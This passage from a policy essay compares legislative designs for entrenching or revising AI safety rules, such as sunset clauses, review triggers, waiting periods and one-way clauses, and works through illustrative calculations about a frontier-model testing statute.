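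Montana's act has no sunset or review clause either, so it lacks the safeguards that Dickinson and Frazier want in AI legislation. Frazier is also a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, and the description of Frazier and Cotton's podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the act "groundbreaking". The act's definition of computing covers hardware, software, machine learning and quantum applications, including systems whose dangers nobody could have assessed in 2025. That weakens the argument a supporter could make that a general freedom goes out of date more slowly than a detailed duty.

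### Designs that leave room for correction

A drafter who worries that legislatures might repeal good rules and keep bad ones has options between an ordinary statute and R. Most of these would face the same legal problem as R if they appeared only in a statute, so they would need a constitution, a voter initiative or a later legislature willing to comply. A sunset clause avoids the problem because it ends the rule unless the legislature acts, and so does a review duty, because it leaves the later legislature free to decide.

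| Design | What it protects | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The power to drop an outdated rule | A useful rule expires because legislators cannot agree to renew it |
| Review trigger | A fresh look when the evidence changes | Legislators ignore the review, or someone controls the trigger |
| Waiting period before repeal | Time to notice a mistake | Useless rules last longer, and a determined majority still wins |
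| Expiring entrenchment | A new rule's early years | The protection is strongest when its authors know least |
| One-way clause | The existing level of safety | Rules accumulate, and courts must decide what counts as weaker |

Dickinson and Frazier favor sunset clauses because renewing a rule then requires evidence for it. Rost suggests a ten-year limit for the consciousness laws. But a sunset clause would help P's opponents. Under R, 34 senators could keep P in force. Under a sunset clause, a president who vetoed the renewal would need only 34 senators to make P expire. The federal ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons", enacted in 1994 with a ten-year term, expired in 2004 when Congress did not renew it.

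A sunset does not guarantee serious review either. Rost compares the consciousness laws with the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the Centers for Disease Control from using funds to "advocate or promote gun control". Funding for research on gun violence fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for 24 years, although the amendment did not ban such research. The amendment was part of an annual spending bill and would have lapsed unless Congress renewed it each year, but this did little to change the policy.

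Dickinson and Frazier also propose sunrise clauses, which delay a law until the agency responsible can enforce it. That avoids empty paperwork, but it would prolong the period in which a law has few defenders, as in Colorado. Opponents could also extend the delay by denying the agency money.

Rost's alternative would require legislators to review the law if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Rost cites Britain's standing committee on animal sentience as a model. This requirement imposes little burden and takes no power from the majority, but legislators can hold the review and change nothing.

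Skladany proposes triggers that would change the rules automatically. P might apply to any model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, regardless of how little computing power was used to train it. That would cover dangerous small models without a new vote, so a minority could not block the update. Some leading developers have made voluntary promises of this kind, but Skladany objects that these promises carry no penalties and let each company decide what is sufficient. A statutory trigger would need an independent tester, because otherwise a developer could avoid the duty by underestimating its model's capabilities.

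A clause could postpone any repeal of an AI safety rule until two years after the vote. Similarly, the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election.

A rough calculation shows when a delay is better than R. Suppose a majority votes to repeal P. If the tests are useless, keeping them costs 1 unit a year. If they are needed, repeal causes damage of 100. R blocks the repeal for ten years, by which time everyone knows which is true. The waiting period lasts two years and gives a mistaken majority an even chance of noticing its error in time. If q is the chance that the majority is mistaken, the average benefits are:

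- R: 100q − 10(1 − q)
- Waiting period: 50q − 2(1 − q)

| Chance that the repeal is a mistake | Average benefit of R | Average benefit of a waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.5 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 12.0 | 8.4 |

With these invented numbers, the waiting period is better until the chance of a mistake reaches about 14 per cent. Above that, R is better because it prevents every mistaken repeal, while the waiting period prevents only half. If a mistaken repeal did more damage, R would be better at a lower chance of a mistake. The calculation leaves out the democratic objection that a majority may be entitled to make its own mistakes.

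A provision that makes AI safety rules hard to repeal could expire after eight years, leaving the rules in force as an ordinary statute. This would give testing laboratories and the safety agency time to establish themselves, and would suit a commitment that rivals need only for a while. But it would also make the rules hardest to change when legislators had the least experience of them.

The US Constitution entrenched one of its worst provisions for a fixed period. Article V ruled out any amendment before 1808 that affected the clause protecting the import of slaves. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first day it could. The expiry date limited how long the protection lasted, but ships brought tens of thousands more enslaved people to the country before 1808.

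A one-way clause would let a simple majority strengthen an AI safety statute but require two-thirds to weaken it. This avoids the complaint that the two-thirds clause in OpenAI's Californian initiative would also have made stronger rules harder to pass. Britain's animal sentience law, which covers vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and some related animals, similarly lets ministers add other invertebrates by regulation but not remove any animal. Montana's act works in the opposite direction, because new restrictions on computing have to pass a demanding test and repeals of old ones do not.

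### Does the amendment strengthen P?

Suppose a one-way clause protects P, which requires a one-week test of each frontier model, and developers release 40 such models a year. A bill would drop the test for the 30 least capable models and extend it to four weeks for the other ten. Both the current rule and the bill use 40 weeks of laboratory time a year. The bill wins 56 votes in each 100-member house, enough to strengthen P but not to weaken it.

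Suppose ten of the 40 models have a dangerous flaw, and that a one-week test finds 30 per cent of such flaws and a four-week test finds 90 per cent. The existing law would then catch three flawed models on average. The bill would catch an average of 4.5 if five of the flawed models are among the ten most capable, but 1.8 if only two are. It therefore strengthens P if more than a third of the flawed models are among the ten most capable, and weakens it if fewer are.

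That proportion may be unknown when the legislature votes. Supporters would argue that the most capable models are the most dangerous, while opponents would argue that developers take less care with smaller ones. A court that followed the lenient approach in *Amwest* would probably uphold the bill, because a reasonable person could believe that it furthered P's purpose. Such a court would also uphold some bills whose sponsors meant to weaken P.

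A stricter rule would treat any bill that removed a duty from any developer as weakening P. Courts could apply this rule easily, and the bill would need 67 votes because 30 models would escape testing. But the rule would block the bill even if it caught 50% more flawed models, because a simple majority could add tests but not replace an ineffective test with a better one. The majority could still require the longer test for ten models and keep the short one for the other 30. That would take 70 weeks of laboratory time instead of 40, and some of the 56 supporters might refuse to impose the extra cost.

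The strict rule is still better if the main fear is that an industry will disguise deregulation as reform, but the lenient rule is better if the main fear is that P uses the wrong test.

### Locking in bad principles

A tool that protects good principles from repeal will protect bad ones too. If legislators persuaded the courts to enforce limits on repeal for the sake of AI safety, another majority could use the same limits to entrench a ban on safety tests or a declaration that no AI can be conscious.

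One reply is that opponents of safety rules can already use the strongest forms of entrenchment. Supporters of a right to compute in New Hampshire sought a constitutional amendment without prompting from a safety campaign. If one side gives up entrenchment, the other can still use it. This reply is a fair defence of using existing routes, such as a voter initiative in California, but a weaker argument for creating a new one. New Hampshire's House rejected the constitutional amendment and later passed the right-to-compute bill. If courts enforced clauses like R, legislators could have added a two-thirds requirement to the bill and obtained much of the amendment's protection without voter approval.

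Another reply is that legislatures should entrench only rules that help people discover and correct mistakes. P arguably qualifies, because outside tests produce evidence about whether the tests are needed, while a declaration that AI is not conscious produces none. But supporters of a right to compute make a similar claim. Barkley and Chinault say the right preserves the freedom to experiment, which is also a way to find out what works. A legislature would have to choose between these claims by majority vote, and under R that choice would bind later majorities that had seen the results.
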